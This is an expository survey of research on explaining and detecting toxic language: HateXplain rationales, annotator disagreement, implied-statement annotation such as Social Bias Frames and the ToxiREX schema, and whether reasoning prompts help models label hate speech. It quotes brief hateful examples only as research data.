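The first three rows come from Mathew and colleagues. In their experiments, training BERT on the words people had marked made it slightly more accurate, but the words it marked then matched theirs less closely. The network whose marked words best matched people's was less accurate than either BERT model.

The 0.120 and 0.539 come from separate studies with different training methods, so they are not a controlled comparison. In a better comparison, Eilertsen and colleagues raised α from 0 to 100 and kept the rest of the setup the same. IoU-F1 rose from 0.019 to 0.572, while accuracy rose only from 0.684 to 0.700. The 0.019 measures a single attention head that had not yet been trained to mark anything, so the model could still have been using sensible words elsewhere.

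SRA's high IoU-F1 calls for the same caution, because training one head to pick out the right words doesn't force the rest of the model to use them. SRA's IoU-F1 was more than four times that of the averaged-markings model, but its comprehensiveness, which measures how much the model's confidence falls when the picked words are removed, was about the same. Its token sufficiency did improve. Overall, there is much stronger evidence that SRA made the explanations more plausible than that it made them more faithful.

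A model can also focus on the right words and still choose the wrong label. One HateXplain post compares letting refugees into a country to letting rabid foxes into a chicken coop. Eilertsen and colleagues report that SRA shifted the model's attention to the words of the metaphor, which annotators had marked. The model still gave a probability of 60% to "offensive" and 39% to "hate speech," the label the annotators had chosen.

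Some of HateXplain's labels may be wrong. Eilertsen and colleagues found 335 test posts, about a sixth of the test set, whose labels they considered doubtful. Without these posts, SRA's accuracy rose from 0.696 to 0.814. Because they found the posts by examining the model's predictions, removing them was almost certain to improve accuracy somewhat. They also acknowledge that some of the doubtful labels may reflect legitimate disagreement.

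### Why annotators mark different words

Muscato and colleagues found an average overlap (IoU) of 0.35 between the words that different HateXplain annotators marked. If two people each marked five words, they would have two or three in common. This overlap is well below the 0.5 that counts as a match when researchers test models, so a typical annotator scored against another would often fail the same test.

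People can agree that a post is hateful and still mark different words, because many posts contain more than one reason for the label. One person may stop after finding enough to justify it, while another marks everything objectionable. Some people mark the name of the group and others mark what the writer says about it. In the sentence about the building, three people who all consider it hateful might reasonably mark three phrases with no words in common, such as "one of them," "always tell" and "moved into the building."

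A majority vote on these markings would select no words, even though the annotators agreed unanimously on the label. Eilertsen and colleagues keep a word if at least half the annotators marked it. When only two people marked a post, one person is enough, so the "majority" marking contains every word that either of them chose.

Majority voting can also discard the reason for a dissenting label. Muscato and colleagues give the example of a post that attacks supporters of illegal immigration and calls them "idiot liberal progressives." Two annotators labeled it hate speech and one labeled it offensive. Only the annotator who chose "offensive" marked "idiot," the one ordinary insult in the post, which may well explain that choice. The majority marking drops "idiot" and is identical to the marking of one of the annotators who chose hate speech.

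Graded markings keep this information because each word's score is the share of annotators who marked it. In the same post, "progressives" would score 1, "liberal" 0.67 and "idiot" 0.33.

Muscato and colleagues tested whether models learn better from graded markings. They used BERT on HateXplain and BERTimbau, a Portuguese version of BERT, on HateBRXplain. HateBRXplain is a set of 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians that two experts annotated. The table compares SRA trained on majority labels and markings with the more plausible of two versions trained on graded ones.

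| Dataset and training | Accuracy | IoU-F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain, majority | 0.696 | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 |
| HateXplain, graded | 0.684 | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| HateBRXplain, majority | 0.904 | 0.716 | 0.745 | 0.831 |
| HateBRXplain, graded | 0.909 | 0.429 | 0.655 | 0.814 |

Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer markings generally work better. For SRA, their results support this on HateXplain, where the graded version also came closer to the spread of the annotators' labels, but not on HateBRXplain, where majority markings scored best on all three plausibility measures. The Brazilian experts agreed more often than HateXplain's annotators, with an alpha of 0.75 for labels and 0.62 for markings, so majority voting discarded fewer of their judgments.

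The highest IoU-F1 on HateXplain, 0.557, is hard to explain because the paper describes the model's training data only as "tokens randomly sampled." The score is unremarkable if the researchers drew these tokens from words that at least one annotator had marked. But if they drew them from the whole post, a model can score well without learning people's reasons, which would be a serious flaw in IoU-F1 as a measure.

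### When no word is responsible

Schouten and colleagues argue that spans are too vague, and they illustrate this with comments from the competition data. They accept that marking works for a comment that simply calls someone an idiot, but their other examples are harder. In a comment that calls someone a "paid liberal hack of stupidity," the annotators marked only "stupidity," though the comment would still be an insult without that word. In "Fits the despicable piece of trash like a glove," the annotators marked nothing, which Schouten and colleagues take to mean that the whole comment was toxic. Yet the comment would seem harmless if "him" replaced "the despicable piece of trash."

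Other toxic messages contain no offensive words. A sentence saying that an ethnic group should be evicted from a country is toxic because of what it proposes. Changing almost any word could change the proposal, so no single word makes it toxic.

The problem is worse when a comment's toxicity depends on context. In one exchange, a user writes that a woman "needs a high-five in the face with a chair," and another replies, "A brick is more effective." The reply is toxic only because of the message before it. Schouten and colleagues then change the first message to a joke that someone's grin calls for a pie to the face, so that the reply introduces the violence. An annotator could mark "brick" in both exchanges, and the identical markings would not show this difference.

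HateXplain's posts come without their conversations, and Mathew and colleagues list the lack of outside context as a limitation of their models.

People also struggle to judge markings on implicit toxicity. Muscato and colleagues asked five people to rate a model's explanations for 40 posts. One post joked that girls who join the Boy Scouts should bring the boys sandwiches "like real women." The model marked words including "joining," "bring," "real" and "women." The raters scored how sensible this looked on a scale from 1 to 5, and their scores ranged from 1 to 4. The marked words are all relevant to the joke, but the reader has to supply the sexist assumption that connects them.

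HateXplain's labels for target groups fill part of this gap, because an annotator who selects "refugees" identifies who the post is about. But the labels don't record the post's claim about refugees, which the structured statements that Schouten and colleagues propose would include.

### What marked words still do well

For explicit toxicity, marked words are often enough explanation. If a long comment contains one slur in its ninth sentence, highlighting it saves a moderator from reading the first eight, and a written explanation would mostly repeat the slur in more words. Small models can mark these words fairly well. On the TRuST dataset, Atil and colleagues found that SpanBERT, a BERT variant designed to predict spans, reached an F1 of 0.70 after training. Without training or examples, GPT-4o reached 0.65 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.53. Much stronger general-purpose models now exist, but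 a small model is still cheaper to run on every comment.

Training on the markings may also reduce bias, though the evidence is mixed. Mathew and colleagues measured how well BERT separated toxic from normal posts that mention the same group, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training on the markings raised the score from 0.762 to 0.807. SRA scored only 0.714, even though the words it marked were much closer to the words people marked.

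Marked words are also unusually easy to test. Anyone who can run the model can delete them and see whether the label changes, without asking people whether the explanation sounds right. A written explanation usually refers to things that aren't in the post, such as a stereotype or an earlier message, so there may be nothing to delete. HateXScore, a later measure for written explanations, includes a similar masking test, but only for words the explanation quotes from the post.

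## ToxiREX and the annotation of what a message implies

An annotator can mark "one of them" in the sentence about the building without recording what the neighbor is claiming about anyone. Several research groups have instead asked annotators to write the claim down. ToxiREX, a 2026 dataset of Reddit threads, also breaks each claim into parts, such as who it is about and whether the writer seems to believe it.

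### Writing down the implication

Most listeners will take "We shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" to imply that women are less qualified. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) introduced a form for recording such implications. Annotators judge whether a post could offend anyone, whether the writer meant it to, and whether it is lewd. If the post targets a group, they name the group, write out the stereotype in a few words and judge whether the writer might belong to the group. The resulting Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) covers 44,671 posts from sources including Reddit joke forums, Twitter and the white supremacist site Stormfront.

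In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) built the Implicit Hate Corpus from tweets by US hate groups and their followers. They divided implicit hate into six categories: white grievance, incitement to violence, inferiority, irony, stereotypes and misinformation, and threats and intimidation. Crowd workers agreed on these categories less than 30% of the time, so three trained research assistants assigned them instead. For each of 6,346 tweets, two annotators then wrote down the target and the implied statement. Most of the hate speech in the corpus is implicit partly because ElSherief and colleagues removed tweets with explicit keywords before the labeling.

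Here is one item from each dataset.

| Field | SBIC | Implicit Hate Corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Post | A joke about Korean artists' names: "I can't hanggul to save my life" | A tweet that asks how Mexico is doing: "people come here because you couldn't build it" |
| Could offend? | Yes | Not asked |
| Meant to offend? | No | Not asked |
| Category | Not asked | Inferiority |
| Group | Korean people | Mexicans |
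| Implied statement | They have weird names | They are incompetent |

Both groups of researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to fill in these fields. Sap and colleagues found that it identified offensive posts fairly well, with an F1 of 0.79, but that the implications it wrote were often generic stereotypes. In one joke, a Black pupil throws a paper ball at the trash can and misses, and his teacher calls him a disgrace to his race. Annotators wrote that the joke assumes Black people are good at basketball, while GPT-2 wrote "black people are trash."

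Free text can also leave it unclear whom a message attacks. One tweet in the Implicit Hate Corpus warns that white people will soon not be a majority anywhere. An annotator named minorities as the target and wrote that they want to take over the world. GPT-2 generated "white people" as the target and a statement that they had been driven out of the country. ElSherief and colleagues consider the two statements aligned, and both do fit the same narrative. But a moderator who saw only GPT-2's output might think the tweet was hostile to white people.

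### Cause, effect, form and meaning

Schouten and colleagues argue in their position paper that this kind of confusion starts with the definitions of toxic language. They find that these definitions rely on four factors.

| Factor | What an annotator has to judge | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Why the writer wrote the message | Hate speech "seeks to silence a minority" |
| Effect | What the message does to readers | Perspective's toxicity: likely to make people leave |
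| Form | Which words the message contains | Perspective's profanity: swear words |
| Meaning | What the message states or implies | Perspective's threat: an intention to hurt someone |

Some definitions instead use other categories, for example by listing insults, threats and denigrating expressions as possible forms of hate speech. Schouten and colleagues object that this leaves the same problem, because annotators may disagree about what counts as an insult.

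They object to defining toxicity by its cause or effect for three reasons. First, such definitions are hard for a classifier to apply. To predict whether a comment will drive people away, it needs some model of the comment's readers, and to tell whether the writer wants to silence a minority, it needs a model of the writer's mind. Second, such a classifier would not explain much. If it had only learned which texts tend to come from malicious people, nobody would know what pattern it was using. Third, these definitions make annotation more subjective. A message can affect readers only through its words or meaning, so an annotator who judges the effect usually has to interpret the message first and then guess what follows. Any disagreement about the meaning carries over to the effect, and the guess adds more disagreement.

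The feasibility objection is the weakest, because it depends on what models can do, and that changes quickly. The evidence for the subjectivity objection is thin. SBIC's annotators agreed on whether the writer meant to offend (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46) almost as well as on which group the post targeted (0.50), although the first is a judgment about the post's cause and the second is about part of its meaning. The objection about explanation is the strongest. If a moderator removes a comment because the writer was malicious, the user will ask what in the comment showed malice, and the moderator will usually have to point to something the writer said or implied.

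Schouten and colleagues concede that some categories, such as mansplaining, depend on causes by definition. A man may explain something to a woman in the same words he would use with anyone, and the explanation is sexist only if he gives it because he assumes that women need things explained.

### Reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are a harder test because the same words can be an insult from a stranger and a term of affection from a friend who belongs to the same group.

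In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied 300 posts that contained one of three slurs, for gay men, Black people and women. For each post, six to nine members of the relevant community decided whether a moderation model should report it as hate speech, once assuming that the writer belonged to the group and once assuming that the writer did not. For the slurs against gay men and Black people, annotators tended to want fewer posts reported when they assumed that the writer was a member. This pattern did not hold for the slur against women, which is now common in everyday speech.

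Perspective gives a post the same score whoever wrote it. When annotators assumed an outsider had written a post with the slur against Black people, Perspective's identity attack score differed by an average of 0.14 from the share of annotators who wanted the post reported. When they assumed the writer was Black, the average difference was 0.42.

Schouten and colleagues could reply that the writer's identity changes what the slur conveys, since an outsider's use expresses contempt for the group while a friend's may express solidarity. This is reasonable, because people use knowledge of the speaker to interpret all sorts of remarks, just as they use the thread to work out who "them" refers to. But then annotators can't judge the meaning without knowing who is writing, which the post often doesn't reveal. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, trained a model to estimate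 whether a writer belongs to the LGBTQ+ community and used what it had learned to help detect reclaimed slurs in Italian and Spanish. Their system did about as well as an ordinary BERT-based classifier.

Knowing the writer's group would not settle every case either. Even when Chance and colleagues told annotators which group to assume, agreement on whether to report a post never exceeded an alpha of 0.25. Agreement on whether the slur was derogatory, a question about meaning, was somewhat higher but still only 0.19 to 0.33. The annotators were a small group recruited through communities for AI researchers, so these figures may not hold for other people, but they suggest that defining toxicity by meaning reduces disagreement only a little.

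### The toxic reasoning schema

Schouten and colleagues turn their argument into a schema, a fixed set of traits that describe an implication. At its center is a proposition about a subject, which belongs to one of three categories:

- A **situation** is something that happens or applies to the subject, such as being evicted.
- A **quality** is part of the subject's nature, such as being intelligent or being vermin.
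- A **behavior** is something the subject does, such as stealing or inventing things.

Polarity records whether the proposition is positive or negative. Positive propositions can also be toxic. One example in ToxiREX credits the white race with inventing every aspect of modern civilization, which praises one group while demeaning all others.

The subject can be the writer or the writer's own group, another participant in the conversation, or someone outside it. If the message compares the subject with another person or group, annotators record that too. Specificity indicates whether an attack is purely personal, targets someone as a member of a group, or targets a whole group. When a group is involved, annotators record its type, such as religion or nationality. Time indicates whether the proposition concerns the past, present or future.

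Another trait, inferential origin, records whether the implication comes from the choice of words, from what the sentence means on its own, or from what it means in context. For example, if someone calls a timid man by a gendered insult, the word alone implies that timidity is feminine, whether or not the speaker intended that.

The remaining traits are attitudes toward the proposition. Annotators judge whether the writer believes it, wants it to be true, and is committed to making it true or takes responsibility for it. They also judge whether a typical person would believe it or want it to be true, and whether an expert would believe it. These are attitudes a reader could infer from the message, not what anyone really thinks.

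Annotators therefore record a writer's intention only as the message expresses it, and they don't need to determine why the writer wrote it. For example, "I'll have you evicted" expresses an intention to evict someone, whether the writer is angry, bluffing or hoping to frighten a neighbor into turning the music down.

### Mapping threats onto the schema

Researchers can translate existing categories into combinations of the schema's traits. For example, the Implicit Hate Corpus defines threats as messages that express a commitment to someone's pain, loss or violation of rights. The schema represents a threat as a negative future situation for the target that the writer believes will happen and intends to bring about.

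Suppose the neighbor adds, "The next one won't last a month." The subject is the next immigrant tenant, the situation is negative and in the future, and the writer seems to believe it. Whether the message is a threat depends on the writer's intention. It might well be a threat if the landlord wrote it, but a neighbor with no say over tenancies could be making a prediction. If the neighbor merely hopes that someone will drive the tenant out, Schouten and colleagues would classify the message as incitement.

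This distinction is clearer than the one in the corpus. ElSherief and colleagues illustrate threats with "All immigration of non-whites should be ended." Most people who write that have no power to end immigration, so the sentence expresses a desire, not an intention, and would count as incitement under the mapping. The writer of another tweet labeled as threatening also expresses a desire, wishing that a man with a gun had been present. Either the corpus's annotators applied the category more broadly than its definition, or the mapping is too narrow. Schouten and colleagues don't present the mapping as definitive and did not test how often it reproduces the corpus's labels.

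### Annotating the sentence about the building

Here is one way to annotate "You can always tell when one of them has moved into the building" in two different threads.

| Trait | Immigrants | Trombone players |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition | Negative behavior: they are bad neighbors | Negative behavior: they are noisy |
| Subject's role | Outside the conversation | Outside the conversation |
| Comparison | Other residents, implicitly | Other residents, implicitly |
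| Specificity | Whole group | Whole group |
| Group type | Nationality | Profession |
| Time | Past and present | Past and present |
| Origin | Meaning in context | Meaning in context |
| Writer believes it | Yes | Yes |
| Writer wants it to be true | No | No |
| Writer is committed to making it true | No | No |
| Typical person believes it | Some would | Probably |
| Typical person wants it to be true | No | No |
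| Expert believes it | No | Probably |

The two columns are nearly identical. A slur on immigrants differs from a joke about trombonists mainly in the type of group and in whether the claim is true, and the sentence itself contains neither piece of information. The schema requires annotators to state these assumptions, which helps a moderator who wants to check them. It doesn't establish which assumptions are right, and it isn't obvious who would be qualified to judge whether immigrants make bad neighbors.

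Other annotations of the first thread are defensible. One annotator could choose a negative quality, reasoning that the neighbor considers immigrants inherently unruly. Another could make the existing residents the subject and record a negative situation, which would turn the remark into a grievance. All three annotators might understand the remark the same way and differ only in which part they consider central.

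### How often context changes the label

Annotators can't reliably label what a message implies unless they can see the thread. Studies seem to disagree about how much this context matters. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) had two groups of crowd workers label the same 250 comments from Wikipedia discussions, but showed only one group the discussion title and the preceding comment. The label changed for only 13 comments (5.2%), and in further experiments the researchers found no evidence that context improved classifiers.

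*Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (Yu, Blanco and Hong, 2022) reports a similar study of 6,846 Reddit replies, which found a much larger effect. Its data includes the exchange about the chair and the brick, in which annotators labeled the reply neutral on its own and hateful in context. Without context, 43% of the replies labeled hateful in context had a different label, as did 74% of the replies that challenged someone else's hate speech. Classifiers also did significantly better with context.

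Much of the contrast comes from what the researchers counted. Most Wikipedia comments are harmless with or without context, so including them lowers the share of labels that context changes. Of the 16 comments that Pavlopoulos and colleagues' annotators considered toxic in context, nine (56%) had seemed harmless without it. That share is in the same range as Yu and colleagues' figure for hate speech, but the sample is very small. Both studies also used different annotators for the two conditions, so some labels would have differed anyway.

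Few posts depend on context, and reading threads takes time. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) proposes training systems to estimate which posts do, so that moderators would know when to read the preceding post.

### How the researchers built ToxiREX

In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) applied their schema to Reddit comments in English, Spanish, German, Turkish, Dutch and Arabic. They started from about 4.5 million comments that Markov, Vossen and another researcher had collected for an earlier study. The comments came from discussions of events such as the Russian invasion of Ukraine and the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey and Syria.

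Reddit discussions branch, since several people can reply to the same comment, and an annotator can't read dozens of comments before each judgment. The researchers therefore cut the discussions into sub-threads, in which each comment replies to the one before. They repeatedly selected the candidate with the lowest value of

|length − 5| + number of comments with more than one reply

A chain of six comments with one branching point scores 1 + 1 = 2. It would be chosen over a chain of exactly five comments with three branching points, which scores 3 and would break up more of the remaining discussion.

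The researchers then filtered the sub-threads by prompting GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to judge whether a comment was hate speech. About 10% of sub-threads passed. GPT-4o also sorted comments into rough categories so that the researchers could choose a varied test set. It filled in the schema itself for the remaining comments, roughly 125,000, and these annotations became the training set. Nearly three quarters of them are for English comments.

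Human annotators, three for each language, labelled the test set of just under 3,000 comments. The paper's abstract describes them as native speakers, but an appendix lists the English annotators' native languages as Dutch, Persian and Russian. All of them are fluent, but a native speaker's knowledge would help most with slang and insinuation.

Annotators saw the sub-thread with one comment highlighted and answered up to 25 questions about it. They stopped early if the comment was harmless or was toxic only because of rude words. Otherwise, they wrote its main toxic implication in a sentence and worked through most of the schema's traits. They also marked the words that referred to the subject, any comparison group and the content of the implication. Software then combined their answers into a summary sentence, such as "An individual will have harm come to them," and the annotators rated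 each attitude toward that sentence from very low to very high.

One thread concerns Ukrainians at a Pride parade in Warsaw. A user asks why the Ukrainians think it's okay to protest in a country that isn't theirs. The annotation records the implied claim that Ukrainian refugees in Poland behave badly compared with Polish citizens, and that the writer believes this but does not want it to be true. The question contains no insult or other term that a word list would flag.

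### Agreement and defensible disagreement

Annotator agreement on ToxiREX was modest. Schouten and colleagues measured it with Fleiss's kappa, which, like alpha, corrects for chance. Kappa averaged 0.42 over the six languages for whether a comment might be toxic. At least one annotator found a toxic implication in nearly 1,200 comments, but all three did in only about 200. For those comments, kappa averaged 0.36 for the subject, 0.24 for the category, 0.14 for polarity and 0.03 for whether the implication drew on a known stereotype.

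Kappa makes agreement on polarity look worse than it was, because annotators labeled most implications negative and kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance. The figure for stereotypes is more worrying, since the mapping uses the stereotype judgment to recognize one of the most common kinds of implicit hate.

The researchers suspected that many disagreements were harmless, so the English annotators reviewed 47 comments that they had agreed had a toxic implication. They corrected their own mistakes and sorted the other differences by cause. Sometimes all the answers were correct. For example, one comment criticized President Erdoğan and discussed whether an earthquake in Turkey was divine punishment. One annotator recorded harm to Muslim Turks, another recorded Erdoğan's bad behavior, and the third recorded his government's bad behavior. In other cases, annotators had read the comment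 differently but accepted each other's readings as valid.

After the annotators corrected their mistakes, their answers for each individual trait were identical or compatible on at least 72% of comments. Schouten and colleagues conclude that the data is of high quality. Agreement on whole propositions was lower. All three annotators originally gave the same complete answer for only 4% of the comments, and counting corrected and compatible answers raised this to 43%. Another 36% had different but valid readings, and the annotators could not explain their disagreements on the remaining fifth or so in any of these ways. In one of these comments, the commenter proposed putting antifa and the Proud Boys in the same jail cell to fight it out. The annotators disagreed about whether this predicted harm or bad behavior, and for whom.

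The review probably gives a favorable picture, because the annotators were judging their own disagreements and considered only comments where they already agreed on the basics. It is still a good reason not to treat every difference as an error. HateXplain's annotators could agree on a label but mark different words, just as ToxiREX's could agree that a comment was toxic but choose different implications. Annotators asked for the "main" implication have to pick one, even though in many comments it isn't clear which is the main one.

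### How to score a partial answer

The schema also makes models harder to evaluate. If a model labels the sentence about the building harmless, it never names a subject, and it's unclear whether it should lose points for that too. Schouten and colleagues report results both ways, once counting an early mistake against every later answer and once scoring later answers only when the model and the annotator both found an implication. They compare models with individual annotators instead of majority labels, which could combine the subject of one implication with the category of another.

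The researchers tested GPT-4o without further training or examples, and XLM-RoBERTa, a much smaller multilingual model that they trained on GPT-4o's annotations. In predicting whether a comment might be toxic, GPT-4o reached an average F1 of 0.77 and XLM-RoBERTa 0.67, compared with 0.50 for guessing labels in proportion to their frequency. The traits were much harder to predict. The table gives F1 scores across all languages.

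| Trait | GPT-4o, early mistakes count | XLM-RoBERTa, early mistakes count | Guessing | GPT-4o, both found an implication | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Group type | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Comparison group | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Category | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Polarity | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
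| Time | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Guessing often beats both models when mistakes in earlier steps count against later ones. This comparison seems unfair to the models, because guessing doesn't require detecting the implication first. On comments where both GPT-4o and the annotator found an implication, GPT-4o usually identified the right subject but chose the right category only about half the time. XLM-RoBERTa did almost as well, scoring 0.74 for subject and 0.48 for category, though on the smaller set of comments where it found an implication. The smaller model's main weakness was detecting toxicity in the first place.

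Even then, the model and the annotator may have described different implications, so the researchers also calculated scores using only the cases where both had marked mostly the same words. GPT-4o's F1 rose to 0.87 for the subject but barely changed for the category, at 0.50. The comments in this subset may simply be easier.

The most informative test compared complete summary sentences for the 47 reviewed comments, which were among the clearest cases in the test set. GPT-4o's sentence was identical to at least one annotator's for 10 comments and differed only slightly for 13 more. For another 10, it matched no annotator's, although the model's free-text description of the implication often did. In those cases, GPT-4o seems to have interpreted the comment correctly but filled in the form badly. For the remaining 14 (30%), it found no implication, even though all three annotators had.

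The results for attitudes come from even fewer comments. GPT-4o matched the human rating of the writer's belief in 45% of 20 cases and came within one step in another 45%. For what an expert would believe, it matched in 12% of 17 cases and was two steps off in 41%. The expert's belief is the trait that distinguished immigrants from trombone players, so an error in rating it could change the verdict. It is unclear how well people would agree with each other on attitudes, because the published agreement figures don't cover them.

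### One model in three roles

GPT-4o selected the comments, annotated the training set and was then evaluated on the test set. This resembles the use of Perspective to both filter training data and grade the resulting models, but it is less circular because people annotated the test set. However, they annotated only sub-threads in which GPT-4o had found something hateful. The researchers expected it to flag too much instead of too little, but it missed 14 of the 47 implications above even in sub-threads that had passed its filter. Its true miss rate on Reddit is probably higher, and the most subtle toxicity is the most likely to be missing from the test set.

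The prompt may have narrowed the selection further because it was about hate speech, while annotators later judged much more broadly whether a comment might be toxic, polarizing or negative toward someone. A model trained on GPT-4o's annotations will also tend to miss what GPT-4o misses. Researchers could measure how much relevant material the selection left out by having people annotate a random sample of the sub-threads that GPT-4o rejected.

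Annotation also takes a lot of work for what it yields. Three people read each of nearly 3,000 comments in context, and all three described a toxic implication in about 200 of them, or 7%. These comments are split across six languages and many traits, so there are few examples of any particular kind of toxicity. Only 19 are in Turkish and 21 in German.

In their position paper, Schouten and colleagues accept that the full schema is too demanding for most datasets. They suggest that annotators keep using familiar categories and answer a short follow-up question about what the chosen category means. Someone who labels a comment a threat, for example, would confirm that the writer intends to harm a person or group. This takes much less work, and it would have caught the tweet about ending immigration. But unlike the full schema, it can't reveal kinds of toxicity that no existing category covers.

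## TRuST, SMARTER and whether reasoning first improves the label

GPT-4o missed some toxic implications in ToxiREX that all three annotators had found. An obvious remedy is to have a model work out what a message implies before it chooses a label. Some researchers ask an existing model to write out its reasoning before it answers, which has sometimes improved detection and sometimes made it worse. Others train a model on written explanations as well as labels. This has produced clearer gains, though it is hard to tell how much the explanations contributed.

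### Reasoning before the answer on TRuST

Atil and colleagues built TRuST by merging five existing datasets, including HateXplain and ToxiGen (a large set of statements GPT-3 wrote about minority groups). Students relabeled 11,498 of the nearly 300,000 texts, and the researchers set aside 982 of these for testing. Models had to decide whether each text was toxic, choose its target group from 24 options and mark the toxic words.

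The table shows some results for the first task. RoBERTa, a small 2019 model similar to BERT, learned from about 10,000 of the students' labels. The general-purpose models received a short definition of toxicity and no examples.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| RoBERTa, trained on TRuST | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
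| GPT-4o, chain of thought | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chain of thought | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, chain of thought | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| o4-mini (reasoning model) | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

Perspective did very badly. About 47% of the test texts are toxic, so flagging every text would give an F1 of 0.64.

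Chain of thought lowered F1 for all three general-purpose models that the table reports with and without it, and the loss came entirely from lower recall. The figures imply that with chain of thought, GPT-4o found about 65 fewer toxic texts and wrongly flagged about 47 fewer harmless ones, so more than half of the flags it dropped had been correct. Atil and colleagues consider missed toxicity worse than false alarms, so by their standard this result is clearly worse. A platform that deletes posts without human review might give more weight to the drop in false alarms.

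Something other than reasoning may have made the models less likely to label a text as toxic. In another experiment, the researchers told the models which group a text concerned. Recall fell to 0.68 and precision rose to 0.74 for both GPT-4o and Claude, while Llama 70B's results barely changed. For GPT-4o and Claude, the extra information had much the same effect as asking them to think step by step.

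The best result for a reasoning model, o4-mini's 0.79, only equals RoBERTa's, and o4-mini has no version without reasoning to compare it with. Two Llama models that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output allow a closer comparison. They scored 0.76 and 0.74, while ordinary Llama models of the same sizes scored 0.78 and 0.76. These differences are too small to mean much, because with 982 texts, an accuracy of about 0.75 has a margin of error of almost three percentage points either way.

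Reasoning did not help the models identify target groups. GPT-4o's F1 was 0.70 with or without it, and Llama 70B's fell from 0.58 to 0.53. The results for marking toxic words were mixed. Llama 70B's score rose from 0.33 to 0.54, but GPT-4o's fell from 0.65 to 0.59.

Atil and colleagues concluded from these results in their preprint that language models have weak social reasoning skills. In the abstract of the published version, from July 2026, they omit that conclusion and write only that current reasoning models "do not reliably improve performance," which fits the evidence better.

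### Telling the model how to reason

"Think step by step" leaves the choice of steps to the model. Chen and Wang (2025), in *Pragmatic Inference Chain (PIC) Improving LLMs’ Reasoning of Authentic Implicit Toxic Language*, argue that chain of thought suits logical problems, whereas understanding an insinuation depends on context, convention and a guess about what the writer is up to. They wrote a prompt with steps for this purpose:

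1. Explain any metaphors and words with special meanings.
2. Explain the comment's literal meaning.
3. Identify anything in its meaning that contradicts gender equality, or answer "None."
4. Judge whether the comment is discriminatory.
5. Choose a label.

Chen and Wang tested the prompt on comments about gender from Weibo and RedNote, two Chinese platforms. They removed openly toxic comments and showed each remaining comment with the post it replied to. They kept the 3,097 comments on which their two annotators agreed. The possible labels were non-toxic, toxic toward women, toxic toward men and "anti-toxic."

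An example in the paper's preprint shows how the steps can help. A commenter uses a character that refers to a cut of beef but sounds like the word for "man," and writes that it was born solely to entertain. Following the five steps, GPT-4o explained the pun and recognized that the comment reduces men to entertainment. With ordinary chain of thought, it made vague remarks about sarcasm and chose the wrong label.

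The table gives accuracy in percent. The safety rules came from a Llama 2 prompt and from policies that OpenAI and DeepSeek had published.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-V2.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 64.0 | 55.0 | 45.0 | 55.2 | 55.3 |
| Chain of thought | 58.5 | 47.0 | 51.6 | 61.8 | 54.3 |
| Safety rules | 72.2 | 61.7 | 52.1 | 63.7 | 58.8 |
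| Five steps | 76.2 | 68.8 | 64.9 | 74.4 | 55.9 |
| Five steps and safety rules | 77.2 | 69.2 | 67.0 | 78.8 | 56.4 |

Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting worsened the performance of GPT-4o and Llama but helped the two DeepSeek models. The five steps improved all four by 12 to 20 percentage points. The performance of QwQ-32B, the only reasoning model in the study, hardly changed with any prompt. Chen and Wang suggest that becoming good at logic made it somewhat worse at this kind of inference, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a single model that also differs in size from the others.

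The improvements are large, but they start from a very low base. Of the 3,097 comments, 2,148 are non-toxic, so a program that always answered "non-toxic" would be right 69.4% of the time. All five models scored below that when given only the question. With the five steps, only GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored above it.

It is also unclear which errors the steps fixed. DeepSeek-V3 initially mislabeled 45% of the comments, although only 31% belonged in any category other than "non-toxic", so it must have mislabeled at least a fifth of the harmless comments. Some of its later improvement may have come from catching puns and some from raising fewer false alarms, which the third step makes easy by offering "None" as an answer.

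### Supplying the missing premise

If a model misses hostility because it fails to draw an inference, it should do better when given that inference. Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) tested this in *SoftHateBench* on hostile arguments that contain no slurs or threats and leave important parts unstated. In the sentence about the building, the unstated premise might be that immigrants make a building worse, and the unstated rule might be that people who do so should be kept out.

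Three small models, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B, judged each text first on its own, then with the missing premise, and finally with both the premise and the rule. Every model's detection rate rose at each stage. On the subtlest texts, Qwen3's rose from 23.0% to 92.4% and then to 94.2%. Su and colleagues conclude that the models could recognize hate speech but had failed to reconstruct the argument behind it.

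The experiment supports the first half of this conclusion better than the second. A premise such as "immigrants make a building worse" is openly hostile, so a model that receives it no longer has to detect anything subtle. Qwen3 clearly recognizes hostility once someone spells it out, but the experiment did not test whether it could have found the premise by reasoning for longer.

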